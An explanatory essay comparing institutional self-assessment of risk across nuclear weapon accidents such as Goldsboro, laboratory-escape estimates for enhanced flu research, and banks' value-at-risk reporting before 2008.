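When the first bomb landed, its impact sensor sent the signal to fire. Only the arm/safe switch prevented a nuclear explosion, according to a 1987 Sandia review quoted in *The final switch* (Wellerstein, 2013).

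The second bomb looked more alarming because the recovery team found its switch on "armed". Sandia's analysis from February 1961, which the government released in 2014, explains why this bomb was not close to exploding. The impact had turned the switch's indicator to "armed" but also damaged the electrical contacts the bomb needed to fire. Its high-voltage battery had not started either.

### How close the first bomb came

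Parker Jones, who supervised weapon safety work at Sandia, wrote a secret two-page memorandum in 1969 reviewing a popular account of the accident. He corrected several errors, including an exaggerated yield, but agreed that the country had narrowly escaped a catastrophe. He wrote that only "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had prevented it, and concluded that this type of bomb had not been safe enough for airborne alert. The memorandum became public only in 2013, after the journalist Eric Schlosser obtained it under the Freedom of Information Act.

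Later accounts disagree about how many safeguards failed. Arms Control Wonk's *Ghosts in the Machine* (2013) reports that three of the four safety devices failed. Bateman's *How the United States Narrowly Avoided "Nuclear Mishap"* gives a more precise version of Jones's count, in which two of the four were "not effective in the air" and a third failed during the fall. Joel Dobson, who wrote a book about the accident, argues in a comment on Wellerstein's article that every safety device worked as designed. This is hard to reconcile with the fact that the pins meant to stop the generator from starting came out without anyone pulling them.

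Even an agreed count would not give the probability of an explosion, because that also depends on how often the last switch would fail in such a crash. In an internal Sandia film that Wellerstein describes, an engineer mentions 30-some incidents in which such a switch moved by accident. Nobody in the film says how many switches were in service or for how long, so the failure rate could still have been low. But Jones considered it credible that the break-up might have connected a live wire to the arming line. This would have been a common-cause failure, because the same event would have removed the pins and turned the switch.

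Something similar happened on the ground in 1962, when staff at an overseas base unloaded four hydrogen bombs from an alert aircraft and found the equivalent switch on every one in the armed position. Stevens (2001), in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, recalls that a seven-month investigation traced all four armed switches to a single loose nut, which had connected an unused heating circuit to an arming line inside the aircraft.

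Partial releases of documents have also misled outsiders. The National Security Archive, a research institute that obtains declassified records, first announced that the second Goldsboro bomb had come closest to exploding. It corrected this two days later, after hearing from Schlosser. Even the secret accounts conflict. According to the 1987 review, the second bomb's conventional explosives detonated on impact, but the official summary reports no explosion.

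### Public and private assurances

After the crash, the Air Force said there had been no danger of a nuclear explosion, according to *Document reveals 1961 nuclear close call over North Carolina*. KVPR's *Document Sheds New Light On The Time The U.S. Almost Nuked Itself* quotes The Guardian's finding that the government repeatedly denied that safety flaws in its arsenal had ever endangered American lives.

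In January 1963, however, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told a closed meeting of officials that only "the slightest margin of chance" had averted a nuclear explosion in North Carolina, and another in Texas. McNamara had a reason to stress the danger, since he was arguing against letting commanders use nuclear weapons without the president's approval. Still, his account was very different from the one the public had heard.

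Before Goldsboro, officials had been just as reassuring in secret. In 1958 the armed forces were introducing "sealed-pit" weapons, which kept the nuclear core permanently inside the explosives. Earlier bombs could not produce a nuclear explosion until the crew inserted the core. In a top-secret paper, the Joint Chiefs of Staff called the risk of accidental detonation "negligible", and an officer told President Eisenhower that it "approaches zero". The military presumably wanted Eisenhower to approve its plans to fly the weapons, but statements made in secret cannot have been propaganda for the public.

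Carlson, in a study at Sandia, was more worried. The study described weapon safety as a matter of playing percentages, because a weapon that was ready for war could not be absolutely safe. But even Carlson put the risk of a spontaneous detonation, leaving out human error, at 1 in 100 million. The optimism before 1961 therefore seems to have been largely sincere. The study also identified a motive for keeping the public calm, since an accidental nuclear explosion could provoke a reaction that forced the military to cut its nuclear forces.

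### Accidents on and off the official list

The official list contains 32 serious accidents between 1950 and 1980 in which nuclear weapons or their parts were lost, destroyed or badly damaged, creating a hazard. The internal studies that Schlosser obtained describe hundreds of mishaps, and more than 1,000 weapons were involved in accidents or incidents between 1950 and 1968. Many of these were minor. In one case, a crewman pulled a handle too hard and dropped a hydrogen bomb seven feet from a parked bomber.

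Some omissions are harder to explain. A reader of Wellerstein's article lists almost 30 more events, from a book by Michael Maggelet and James Oskins, that appear to meet the official definition of an accident. Maggelet replied that one of them should be removed because the weapon contained no nuclear material. The definition also depends on damage and hazard rather than on how close a bomb came to exploding, so the Defense Department did not count the 1962 incident in which a loose nut left four bombs armed.

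The military could not hide accidents abroad as easily. In January 1966, a B-52 collided with a refuelling plane over Palomares in Spain, killing seven people. Conventional explosives in two of the B-52's four bombs went off and scattered plutonium over the village, and a third bomb lay in the sea for months. American policy was to neither confirm nor deny the presence of nuclear weapons, and at one point Air Force press officers told journalists that they had still not found "the thing that is not a bomb". The Spanish government also wanted to avoid the subject.

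Two years later, a B-52 crashed on the sea ice near Thule, an American base in Greenland, and the conventional explosives in all four of its bombs detonated. Bombers flew over Thule to tell headquarters if an attack had destroyed the early-warning station there. An accidental nuclear explosion might have looked like such an attack. Fred Iklé, a former senior defence official, believed it would have brought the United States very close to nuclear war.

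The United States cut back airborne alert after Palomares and ended it after Thule, seven years after Goldsboro. Stevens understood that the cutback came because the flights had become expensive and, with more missiles in service, less important, so publicity may not explain both decisions. Secrecy did not prevent every repair. After Goldsboro, officials took the remaining bombs of that type out of service until technicians had installed a safety modification. Sandia had designed the modification before the crash, but the Air Force had not yet fitted it to all the bombs. Stevens knew of no procedure for checking whether the services installed such modifications promptly.

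### What 32 accidents without a nuclear explosion can show

None of the 32 accidents caused a nuclear explosion. If each had the same independent probability *p* of causing one, the 95 percent upper bound on *p* comes from

$$(1-p)^{32} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.089$$

The record therefore rules out only a risk above about 9 percent per accident. The chance of getting through all 32 accidents without a nuclear explosion would have been 72 percent if the risk were 1 in 100, and 99.997 percent if it were 1 in a million. The clean record is only about 1.4 times as likely at the lower risk, so it hardly helps to distinguish between the two. It gave neither officials proof that the risk was close to zero nor critics grounds to claim that the country had probably been very lucky.

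The bound should arguably be higher. According to the list under Wellerstein's article, the nuclear core was not inside the bomb in about a dozen of the 32 accidents, so a nuclear explosion was impossible in those cases. With only 20 relevant accidents, the bound rises to 14 percent. Counting minor mishaps would lower it, to 0.3 percent if there were 1,000 independent incidents without an explosion. But that bound would apply to the average incident, usually a small mishap, and the risk could be much higher when a bomb is torn out of a disintegrating aircraft.

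The absence of an accidental nuclear explosion proves little about the safety of the weapons. Failures of individual parts are more informative, as the O-ring damage was for the Space Shuttle. Every switch that moved by accident and every pin that came out is evidence about how the safeguards behave. Most of this evidence was in classified reports, so the public knew that no accident had caused a nuclear explosion but not how many safeguards had failed.

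### The standard of one in a million

In March 1968, two months after Thule, the Defense Department set numerical limits for new weapons. Carl Walske, who chaired the committee that linked the department with the Atomic Energy Commission, put them in a letter that the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990) reprints. In normal storage and handling, the chance of an accidental nuclear detonation was to be at most 1 in a billion over a bomb's lifetime. In an accident such as a crash or fire, it was to be at most 1 in a million. (The National Security Archive describes the standard as a yearly risk for the whole arsenal, but the letter applies the second limit to each accident.)

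Stevens explains how officials arrived at these numbers. An earlier requirement of 1 in a million did not specify whether it applied per weapon, per year or per accident. If it applied per weapon, an arsenal of 10,000 would have a 1 in 100 chance of an accidental detonation, which no politician could accept. A limit of 1 in a billion per weapon reduced this to 1 in 100,000, which seemed tolerable.

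Choosing a design target this way is reasonable, but setting a target doesn't show that any weapon meets it. Stevens describes the origin of an earlier figure of 1 in a million for a related danger, in which a blow or fire sets off a bomb's explosives at a single point. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the nuclear part, put the chance of a nuclear explosion at about 1 in 1,000 if the detonation started at a particular point. The chance of its starting there was "say" another 1 in 1,000, and multiplying the two gave 1 in a million. Stevens saw this as an example of a basic weakness in probabilistic risk assessment. In April 1968, Walske prevented this calculation by applying the limit to a detonation starting at any point.

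In the mid-1970s, a formal review found that nobody could calculate how unsafe the existing weapons would be in some accidents. Senior officials decided that, since no accidental nuclear detonation had occurred, they could order more studies and improve the arsenal gradually. The lack of a past detonation was too little evidence to justify that decision, and NASA's managers made a similar mistake a decade later.

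### Peurifoy's campaign inside Sandia

Bob Peurifoy became Sandia's director of weapon development in September 1973, read the accident reports and concluded that the country was "living on borrowed time". By then, Sandia had invented a safer firing system. Two "strong links" keep electricity away from the detonators. One closes only after the crew enters a coded signal, and the other only after the weapon goes through the motion of a real flight. A "weak link" fails early in a fire and disables the weapon.

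Peurifoy required this system in all new designs and wanted Sandia to recommend refitting existing weapons. Some Sandia managers objected that a refit would imply that Sandia had made mistakes and would take money from research, and that it was unnecessary because new weapons would eventually replace the old ones. Management had shown a similar concern for Sandia's reputation in the 1960s, when it recalled a memorandum by an engineer, Tom Brumleve, titled "Let's Get Serious About Nuclear Safety", and kept a single copy on file. Stevens, who had reviewed the memorandum and thought it unfair, says that management did act on Brumleve's concerns.

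In 1974 Glenn Fowler, a Sandia vice president, signed a letter recommending that the government refit or retire seven types of air-delivered weapon. Peurifoy recalled that it caused "fireworks" in Washington because officials could no longer plausibly deny knowing about the problem. His colleague Stan Spray then brought charred and crushed components to briefings for officials, which more than 5,000 people from outside Sandia had attended by 1990. Stevens remembers that some senior officials were furious, while Spray recalls mostly receptive audiences, followed by delays over budgets and procedure.

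The Defense Department accepted Sandia's recommendations in principle in 1979 but gave priority to building new weapons. In September 1980, a B-52 carrying nuclear missiles caught fire at Grand Forks, North Dakota, and the wind happened to blow the flames away from the missiles. That same week, a fuel leak blew up a missile in its silo near Damascus, Arkansas, and threw its nine-megaton warhead out of the silo. A presidential task group later found it "distressing" that engineers had identified the technical remedies in 1973 but modifications did not begin until 1984.

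Progress came quickly once outsiders took an interest. Peurifoy briefed Senator John Glenn for 30 minutes in 1989, and Glenn raised the matter with the energy secretary. In 1990, the Washington Post published a series of articles that used Peurifoy as a key source. That June, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney removed a short-range missile that Peurifoy considered unsafe from bombers on alert, and in December he made the order permanent. The end of the Cold War also helped, because the military now gave up less by withdrawing a weapon.

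Three physicists, led by Sidney Drell, reviewed the arsenal for Congress and reported in December 1990. The Drell panel praised the departments' safety record but was concerned that serious problems had gone unattended for at least a decade. It recommended the modern firing system for every weapon and wanted the burden of proof to fall on whoever called a weapon safe. The published findings also led Britain to set up a review of its own nuclear weapons (Hansard, 1991).

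After he retired, Peurifoy also accused the managers of the weapons programme of inventing problems to increase its budget and protect jobs. According to Nuclear Watch New Mexico (2019), he rejected claims that ageing warheads needed replacement or that safety had to improve further. Institutions that could gain from understating a danger when a repair threatened their plans could therefore also gain from exaggerating one to justify a new project.

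### The case for the weapons establishment

The official assurances have some support. The arm/safe switches on both Goldsboro bombs were on "safe" when the bombs left the aircraft, and the switch that was needed to prevent a detonation worked. Between the end of airborne alert in 1968 and the Drell report, no American weapon accident scattered plutonium. In the 1990s, the Los Alamos Study Group's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* judged the weapons that were due to remain in the arsenal to be fully protected against accidental nuclear explosion. The group campaigns for disarmament, so it had no obvious reason to favor the weapons laboratories.

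There were also military reasons for secrecy. Detailed wiring diagrams could help someone set off a stolen bomb, and Stevens himself argued in 1961 that fewer people should have access to the manuals. But that risk is a better reason for withholding diagrams than for telling people in North Carolina that they had been in no danger.

The National Security Archive (2022) published fuller versions of Sandia's Goldsboro reports, which confirm that the arm/safe switch prevented the first bomb from detonating. It also published a report on an accident in South Dakota in December 1964, when a rocket fired inside a missile silo and a 1.2-megaton warhead fell about 75 feet. The Air Force was ready to move the damaged warhead without outside advice, but the laboratories' experts persuaded it to wait because they feared that static electricity could cause a detonation.

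In his history, which was part of the same release, Stevens wrote that the public should understand that the risk of an unintended nuclear detonation "cannot be zero and cannot ever be really known". He had wanted the history to circulate widely among weapons specialists, but the Department of Energy raised its classification. In the less secret version, the department's rules allowed him to repeat only the official paragraph on Goldsboro, and the censors removed much of the rest of that section before releasing it.

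## Virologists' estimates of laboratory escape and unreported accidents

Outsiders could not check what officials said about nuclear weapons because the accident reports were secret. But virologists have debated the dangers of their own work in scientific journals, where anyone can check the arithmetic. The debate is mostly about laboratory-acquired infections, which workers catch from material they handle, and how likely one is to start a pandemic.

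In 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus medical centre in Rotterdam, announced that his group had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread between ferrets. H5N1 does not spread easily between people, but it has killed around 60 percent of those with known infections. According to Undark's *The Challenges of Calculating a Lab Leak Risk*, Fouchier called the new virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make." Supporters said such work would help the world prepare for pandemics. In 2014, after safety lapses at its own laboratories, the US government stopped funding such experiments while it reviewed the risks.

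### Two estimates from the same four infections

Both sides began with reports that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had collected from laboratories handling the most tightly regulated pathogens. Between 2004 and 2010, these laboratories reported 11 infections, four of them at biosafety level 3 (BSL-3), the second-highest of four containment levels. An average of 292 laboratories operated over the seven years, for a total of 2,044 laboratory-years.

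Klotz and Sylvester (2014), in *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen*, divided four by 2,044 and got 0.2 percent per laboratory per year. The true BSL-3 rate should be higher, because the 2,044 years include laboratories at other levels, which the CDC did not list separately. If ten laboratories did this research for ten years, the chance of at least one infection would be

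$$1-(1-0.002)^{100} \approx 0.18$$

*Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Galvani, 2014) uses the same rate and cites estimates that an infected worker has a 5 to 60 percent chance of starting an outbreak. Multiplying the two gives each laboratory a 0.01 to 0.12 percent chance of causing an outbreak each year.

In January 2015, Fouchier, in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, objected that these figures ignored the precautions in his laboratory. None of the 11 infections involved a virus, so he started from fewer than one viral infection in 70,000 person-years, the total for everyone with access to the American laboratories. He then applied a series of reductions:

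| Step | Factor | Basis | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chance of infection per worker per year** | | | |
| No viral infections in 70,000 person-years | | Measured, but includes people who worked with bacteria | 1 in 70,000 |
| Airtight cabinets, protective equipment, training, working in pairs | ÷ 10 | Assumed | 1 in 700,000 |
| Vaccination | × 0.35 | Measured for ordinary flu vaccines | 1 in 2 million |
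| Antiviral drug after an exposure | × 0.2 | Measured in flu studies | 1 in 10 million |
| **Chance that an infected worker starts an outbreak** | | | |
| Earlier estimates | | Modelled | 5–60% |
| Vaccinated and treated workers shed less virus | ÷ 100 | Assumed, with citations | 0.05–0.6% |
| Quarantine reduces contacts from about 100 to one or none | ÷ 100 | Assumed to work every time | 0.0005–0.006% |
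| Virus spreads less well in people than pandemic flu | ÷ 2 | Assumed | 0.00025–0.003% |

Ten people had access to the laboratory, so Fouchier expected less than one infection per million years. Even with the highest figure for onward spread, the yearly chance of an outbreak was

$$10 \times 10^{-7} \times (3\times10^{-5}) = 3\times10^{-11}$$

or one in 33 billion years. Fouchier called this negligible, since the Earth is only about 5 billion years old. The result is about 40 million times lower than the critics' figure. The two measured reductions, for the vaccine and the drug, lower the risk by a factor of 14, while the four assumed ones lower it by a factor of 200,000.

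### If the safeguards fail together

Like the reactor calculations, this multiplication is valid only if no common cause can disable several safeguards at once. In their *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, Lipsitch and Inglesby cited three recent incidents at the CDC in which staff removed dangerous material from BSL-3 containment because they wrongly believed it was safe. If that happened with Fouchier's virus, the people who received it might have no vaccine, airtight cabinet or quarantine plan, and might not know they needed them.

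Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that all the safeguards fail together, which leaves only Fouchier's starting infection rate and his assumption that the virus spreads half as well as pandemic flu. At the high end of his range, the yearly chance of an outbreak becomes

$$0.99\times(3\times10^{-11}) + 0.01\times(4.3\times10^{-5}) \approx 4.3\times10^{-7}$$

or one in 2.3 million years. That is about 14,000 times his result, and almost all of it comes from the 1 percent. With the critics' infection rate in place of his, it would be one in about 170,000 years.

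Lipsitch and Inglesby made this point more generally, citing work by Toby Ord and colleagues. When a calculation produces an extremely small probability, the chance that the calculation is wrong may be much larger, and the estimate should allow for it.

### The replies to Fouchier

Lipsitch and Inglesby also rejected Fouchier's starting infection rate, because he had left out infections with bacteria but kept the working time of the people who handled bacteria. Lipsitch and Inglesby knew of no evidence that virology laboratories have fewer accidents than bacteriology laboratories. Even if 70,000 person-years were the right total, zero infections in that time would not rule out a rate three times as high as the one Fouchier used.

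People with permission to enter a laboratory may also spend little time there. At one US government institute that recorded actual hours, workers caught three infections in 634,500 hours of BSL-3 work. That is about a 1 percent chance of infection per full-time year of work (roughly 2,000 hours), or about 660 times Fouchier's starting rate.

Lipsitch and Inglesby called the factor of 10 for equipment and training arbitrary, though they agreed that such precautions deserve some credit. Many workers in the American data already had vaccines and prompt treatment, so counting these again understated the risk. They thought vaccination and drugs would make an infected worker five to eight times less infectious, rather than 100 times. Quarantine helps only if somebody notices the infection. One modelling study estimated a 5 to 15 percent chance that nobody would, which alone would limit the benefit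 of quarantine to a factor of about 7 to 20.

Fouchier argued that a virus adapted to ferrets would probably spread less well among people and kill fewer of them. None of the six ferrets that caught the altered virus through the air died, but a sample that small rules out only death rates above 46 percent, and a lower rate could still be catastrophic. Lipsitch and Inglesby added that the experiments were supposed to help predict which viruses could spread among people, so if the results do not carry over from ferrets to people, the research is less useful as well as less dangerous.

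They suspected that Fouchier had changed his description of the virus to make the research seem less risky. He had an interest in restarting the research, and his letter disclosed his funding and a related patent. But he may also have had an interest in calling the virus so dangerous in 2011, since that made the discovery look more important.

In April 2015, Klotz, in *Comments on Fouchier’s Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time*, calculated the chance of at least one infection escaping into the community over ten years:

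| Yearly chance per laboratory | One laboratory | 30 laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 (from the CDC data) | 2% | 45% |
| 1 in 5,000 (ten times safer) | 0.2% | 5.8% |
| 1 in 1 million (Fouchier) | 0.001% | 0.03% |

Klotz then assumed that an escape would have a 10 percent chance of causing a pandemic, and that the pandemic would kill 140 million people. Even with Fouchier's infection rate, this gave an expected 4,200 deaths over the decade, or 14 per laboratory per year. Klotz wrote that no ethics board would approve a study expected to kill 14 people a year.

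Fouchier's *Reply to “Comments on Fouchier’s Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time”* said that only slightly more than a handful of laboratories did such work, all with rigorous precautions. He also objected that no recorded flu pandemic had been as deadly as the one Klotz assumed, and that Klotz gave no reason for putting the chance of onward spread at 10 percent. Using Fouchier's own figure for that chance, about 1 in 100,000, lowers the expected deaths from 4,200 to less than one. The two therefore disagreed mostly about what happens after a worker is infected, and neither had much data on that.

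Fouchier conceded that the factor of 10 needed further analysis, that some flu strains had no readily available vaccine, and that biosafety measures could not stop somebody from deliberately taking a virus out of the lab. He did not publish a revised total.

### Whether the critics' figures are too high

An average rate for American BSL-3 laboratories probably overstates the risk in a laboratory with airtight cabinets and vaccinated staff. As Fouchier noted, the CDC incidents caused no infections. Klotz and Sylvester's worst case, a 27 percent chance of a pandemic from ten laboratories in ten years, is especially weak. They combined the escape rate from an assessment of a planned animal-disease laboratory in Kansas with a 30 percent chance of onward spread, the top of Klotz's range for flu.

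Fouchier also pointed out that a decade of flu transmission studies had produced no recorded infections. That is weak evidence, because few laboratories were involved. If six laboratories had worked for all ten years and infections occurred at the critics' rate, there would have been an 89 percent chance of no infections.

The US government commissioned its own analysis from the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific, which finished it in 2016. Undark reports that Gryphon expected one accidental infection from American flu and coronavirus laboratories every 3 to 8.5 years, each with about a 1 in 250 chance of causing a pandemic. That implies one pandemic about every 750 to 2,100 years. Gryphon's estimate of the chance of onward spread is 12 to 150 times lower than the critics' but more than 100 times higher than Fouchier's, although Gryphon's covers a broader range of laboratories and viruses.

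Even Gryphon's co-founder, Rocco Casagrande, thought calculating the absolute risk was a bad idea because data on human error were so scarce. Baruch Fischhoff, a psychologist who advised on the government's review, called the 1,021-page report conscientious but "essentially unauditable". Klotz does not think the data are too poor and has continued to publish estimates, though he now considers his 2012 figures out of date.

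The critics were not neutral either. Klotz opposes nearly all research on enhanced pandemic pathogens, and Lipsitch and Galvani were arguing for other kinds of flu research. But they calculated their infection rate from actual infections, with few further assumptions. The risk in Fouchier's laboratory may well have been far below 0.2 percent a year, but his calculation is not a good reason to believe it was as low as one in a million.

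### Two assessments of a laboratory in Kansas

Official estimates can change just as much when an institution revises its own assumptions. The US Department of Homeland Security planned a laboratory in Manhattan, Kansas, to study pathogens including the virus that causes foot-and-mouth disease, which is highly contagious among cattle and pigs. Congress withheld construction money until the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, had reviewed the department's risk assessment.

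The 2010 assessment implied a roughly 70 percent chance that an escape would cause an outbreak during the laboratory's 50-year life, at a cost of $9 billion to $50 billion. The Council thought the risk could be significantly higher. Its *Evaluation of a Site-Specific Risk Assessment* (2010) found that the department had left out the daily cleaning of large animal rooms, as well as the nearby veterinary clinics and football stadium.

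Two years later, the department put the chance of an accidental release at 0.11 percent over 50 years, more than 600 times lower. The National Research Council's *Evaluation of the Updated Site-Specific Risk Assessment* (2012) called the new assessment a substantial improvement and said that better building plans might explain some of the fall. But it found that "questionable and inappropriate assumptions" had made the estimate artificially low.

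The department treated events as independent when they could be linked, and in one case assumed that staff would make several times fewer errors than similar workers elsewhere. It also multiplied optimistic values together while calling them conservative. If three values are each ten times too low, their product is a thousand times too low. Lipsitch and Inglesby said Fouchier had also multiplied optimistic values that he called conservative.

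Some of the department's errors raised its estimate. The Council found that the department had greatly overstated the danger from earthquakes and tornadoes, rating them about 20 times more likely than routine work to cause a release. The department put the chance of a release through routine work at only about 1 in a million per year, similar to Fouchier's figure for an infection. The Council considered human error an important risk in such facilities, so the department's estimate was lowest for the kind of release that most warranted concern.

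The department wanted to build the laboratory, so it stood to gain from a low estimate of the risk, but its own first assessment was alarming. Klotz and Sylvester trusted the Council more than the department because the Council's members had nothing at stake.

### How many accidents go unreported

All these estimates depend on people noticing and reporting accidents. Lessa, Succi and da Silva (2025), in *Evaluation of underreporting occupational accidents among workers who handle laboratory animals*, compared what 53 volunteers at a Brazilian research institute remembered with the official records. The volunteers described 29 accidents between 2014 and 2019 and believed they had reported 18 of them. The researchers found records of only 16, so 13 (45 percent) were missing.

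Fourteen workers explained why they had not reported an accident. Eight considered it minor, two did not want to report it and two said there was no procedure for treating it. One blamed bureaucracy, and another said such accidents happened too often. None of the fourteen mentioned fear of punishment, so most of the accidents seem to have gone unreported because reporting was inconvenient or the accidents were familiar, rather than because workers wanted to conceal them. But the sample was small, and most of the accidents were bites, scratches and other injuries, not infections with dangerous viruses.

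If infections went unreported at the same rate, the critics' 0.2 percent would rise to about 0.36 percent, a small change compared with the 2,000-fold gap between their infection rate and Fouchier's. But infections may be easier to miss than bites, because an infected worker may have no symptoms or may blame an illness on something else. Lipsitch and Inglesby noted that many high-containment laboratories do not routinely test workers' blood for signs of past infection.

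Canada has better data because the law there requires licensed laboratories to report exposures. *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins* (Balbontin, Gauthier and colleagues, 2024) reports 361 exposures affecting 781 people from 2016 to 2022, with 10 confirmed and 15 suspected laboratory-acquired infections. Dividing the infections by the period's 6,795 licence-years gives an annual rate of 0.15 percent per licence for confirmed infections, or 0.37 percent including suspected ones.

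The critics' 0.2 percent lies between these figures, but the comparison is rough because most Canadian licences cover milder pathogens than those in BSL-3 laboratories. The people who reported the exposures also rated their severity, and called 84 percent of them minor or negligible.

Canadian laboratories reported 71 confirmed exposures affecting 132 people in 2024, according to *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024* (Tran, Gauthier and colleagues, 2025). One exposure led to a confirmed infection and two to suspected infections, all with bacteria. The rate was 67.5 exposures per 1,000 licences, up from 61.5 in 2023. Tran and colleagues think greater familiarity with the reporting system may explain part of the increase, so it does not necessarily mean that laboratories are becoming more dangerous. They say some accidents may still go unreported,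 but they cannot estimate how many.

Most countries have no comparable system. In *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories*, Garbuglia, Zulian and colleagues (2026) attribute this to a lack of mandatory reporting and of penalties for failing to report. They cite a review of 309 incidents from 2000 to 2021, eight of them fatal. Procedural errors by staff accounted for 69.3 percent of the incidents. The total is equivalent to about 14 incidents a year worldwide, while Canada alone confirmed more than one infection a year. The review therefore probably misses many accidents, so it can show what tends to go wrong in a laboratory but not how often.

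Some accidents release a pathogen without first infecting a worker. In 2007 foot-and-mouth virus leaked from a damaged waste pipe at a British high-containment site and caused an outbreak. In 2019 the use of expired disinfectant in Lanzhou, China, released *Brucella* bacteria into the air, and health officials had recorded 10,528 cases by the end of November 2020. Fouchier's calculation covered only infected workers, so it left out accidents like these. Better reporting would help fill such gaps, and aviation's confidential reporting system is one possible model.

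### Private and published views on Covid-19

In the debate over the origin of Covid-19, some virologists expressed more doubt in private than in print. In March 2020, Kristian Andersen and four colleagues wrote in *Nature Medicine* that they did not believe any laboratory-based scenario was plausible. Their private messages, which a US House subcommittee released in 2023, show that in early February 2020 Andersen considered a laboratory escape likely, and a co-author worried about the uproar if serious scientists accused China of even an accidental release. Andersen still had some doubts in April, after the paper appeared.

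Republicans on the subcommittee accused the group of playing down a possibility that its members took seriously. Andersen and a co-author testified that new evidence, including related viruses found in pangolins, had changed their minds, and denied that anyone had pressured them. Scientists often abandon an early hypothesis, so the February messages alone do not show that the article was insincere. Andersen's later doubts are better evidence that the article sounded more certain than at least one author felt. None of the messages establishes where the virus came from, and scientists still disagree about it.

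### US policy in 2025 and 2026

The US government resumed funding for experiments like Fouchier's in 2017, and officials then privately reviewed the risks and benefits of proposed work. In 2025 President Trump ordered funding agencies to pause or review "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which gives pathogens new properties such as the ability to spread more easily. A new White House policy followed in the summer of 2026.

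According to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report, new US rules on high-risk pathogen research ban federal funding for seven kinds of experiment, including those that could make a pathogen spread more easily. An independent board will review other potentially dangerous proposals, which funding agencies used to review themselves. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding and be barred from new federal life-science grants for up to five years.

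Forty projects that officials paused in 2025 remain on hold. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight, said the policy could prove too loose or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, expected it to discourage infectious-disease research in general.

The board takes the final judgment away from the agencies that fund the work. But researchers and their universities must still identify dangerous projects and assess the risks before they apply, so people who want the research to go ahead will continue to make the first estimate.

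## Banks that measured their own risk before 2008

Like the virologists, large banks made the first estimate of the danger in their own work. But a trading desk makes or loses money every day, so regulators could compare a bank's estimates with about 250 results a year instead of waiting decades for an accident. Regulators also used the estimates to set each bank's minimum capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything. Banks generally prefer to borrow more and hold less capital, so a high estimate was immediately expensive.

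### What value at risk leaves out

Banks reported their trading risk to regulators as 99 percent value at risk (VaR), the loss they expected to exceed on only 1 percent of days. One common method, historical simulation, applies each past day's price changes to today's portfolio. Suppose a bank does this for the last 500 days, and the six largest losses are $40 million, $31 million, $24 million, $19 million, $16 million and $12 million. Losses exceed $12 million on five of the 500 days, or 1 percent, so the VaR is $12 million.

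If the worst loss were $400 million instead of $40 million, the VaR would still be $12 million, but the expected shortfall (the average of the five worst losses) would rise from $26 million to $98 million.

Historical simulation also ignores anything outside its data window. A crash 501 days ago has no effect on this bank's VaR, and neither does a crash that has never happened. Regulators required only one year of data, so a bank that used the minimum in early 2007 estimated its risk from a calm year.

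### How the capital rule worked

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international banking standards, let banks use their own models for trading risk from the mid-1990s. A bank calculated its VaR over ten days, often by multiplying the one-day figure by the square root of 10, and then multiplied the result by at least 3. The bank in the example would need about $114 million of capital.

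To discourage low estimates, the Basel Committee's *Supervisory Framework for the Use of "Backtesting"* (1996) tied the multiplier to the number of days in the past year on which the bank lost more than its VaR. Supervisors counted these days as exceptions. An accurate model should produce about 2.5 exceptions a year, and the multiplier rose if there were more than four.

If a bank understates its VaR by a fraction *u*, the saving exactly cancels the higher multiplier *k* when

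$$(1-u)\,k = 3 \quad\Rightarrow\quad u = 1-\frac{3}{k}$$

| Exceptions in a year | Multiplier | Understatement above which the bank still saves capital |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 3.00 | 0% |
| 5 | 3.40 | 11.8% |
| 6 | 3.50 | 14.3% |
| 7 | 3.65 | 17.8% |
| 8 | 3.75 | 20.0% |
| 9 | 3.85 | 22.1% |
| 10 or more | 4.00 | 25.0% |

Understating VaR also makes exceptions more likely. If daily results follow a bell curve, a bank that understates VaR by 12 percent should expect about five exceptions a year, and one that understates it by 25 percent should expect about ten. The multiplier therefore does little more than offset the bank's savings after a delay.

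Suppose a bank that reported honestly would need $1 billion of capital. Understating VaR by 12 percent frees $120 million immediately. If the bank then has five exceptions over the next year, its requirement rises to $997 million, almost the same as under honest reporting. In the meantime it has had the use of the $120 million, and it may now be able to raise capital more cheaply. It also has a better than 40 percent chance of having four or fewer exceptions, which carry no penalty.

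Because the multiplier stopped at 4.00, a bank that understated its VaR by 40 percent needed 20 percent less capital than an honest one, even after the maximum penalty. But a bank with five or more exceptions also had to prove that its model was sound, and after ten exceptions the regulator could make it use a harsher standard formula. Understating was therefore most attractive to a bank that was short of capital and less concerned about the following year.

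### Whether weaker banks understated more

Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, tested this with the public filings of 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe. Their main sample has 497 quarterly observations from 2002 to 2013. A bank that takes more risk should report a higher VaR, but its losses should still exceed that VaR on only one day in 100, or 0.63 times a quarter. If losses exceed VaR more often when a bank has a stronger motive to save capital, the motive may be affecting its estimates.

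The banks averaged 0.09 exceptions a quarter in 2002–2006, 1.52 in 2007–2009 and 0.15 in 2010–2013. The average over the whole period was 0.54, which makes their risk estimates look accurate but obscures these differences. The Swiss bank UBS had 25 exceptions in its worst quarter.

Begley and colleagues compared each bank with its own average and with other banks in the same quarter, to control for lasting differences in skill and for market-wide shocks. When a bank's equity (its capital as a share of its assets) was one standard deviation lower, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the following quarter. They estimate that this corresponds to understating VaR by about 20 percent. The effect was much stronger at banks with large trading businesses, which had more to gain from understating risk.

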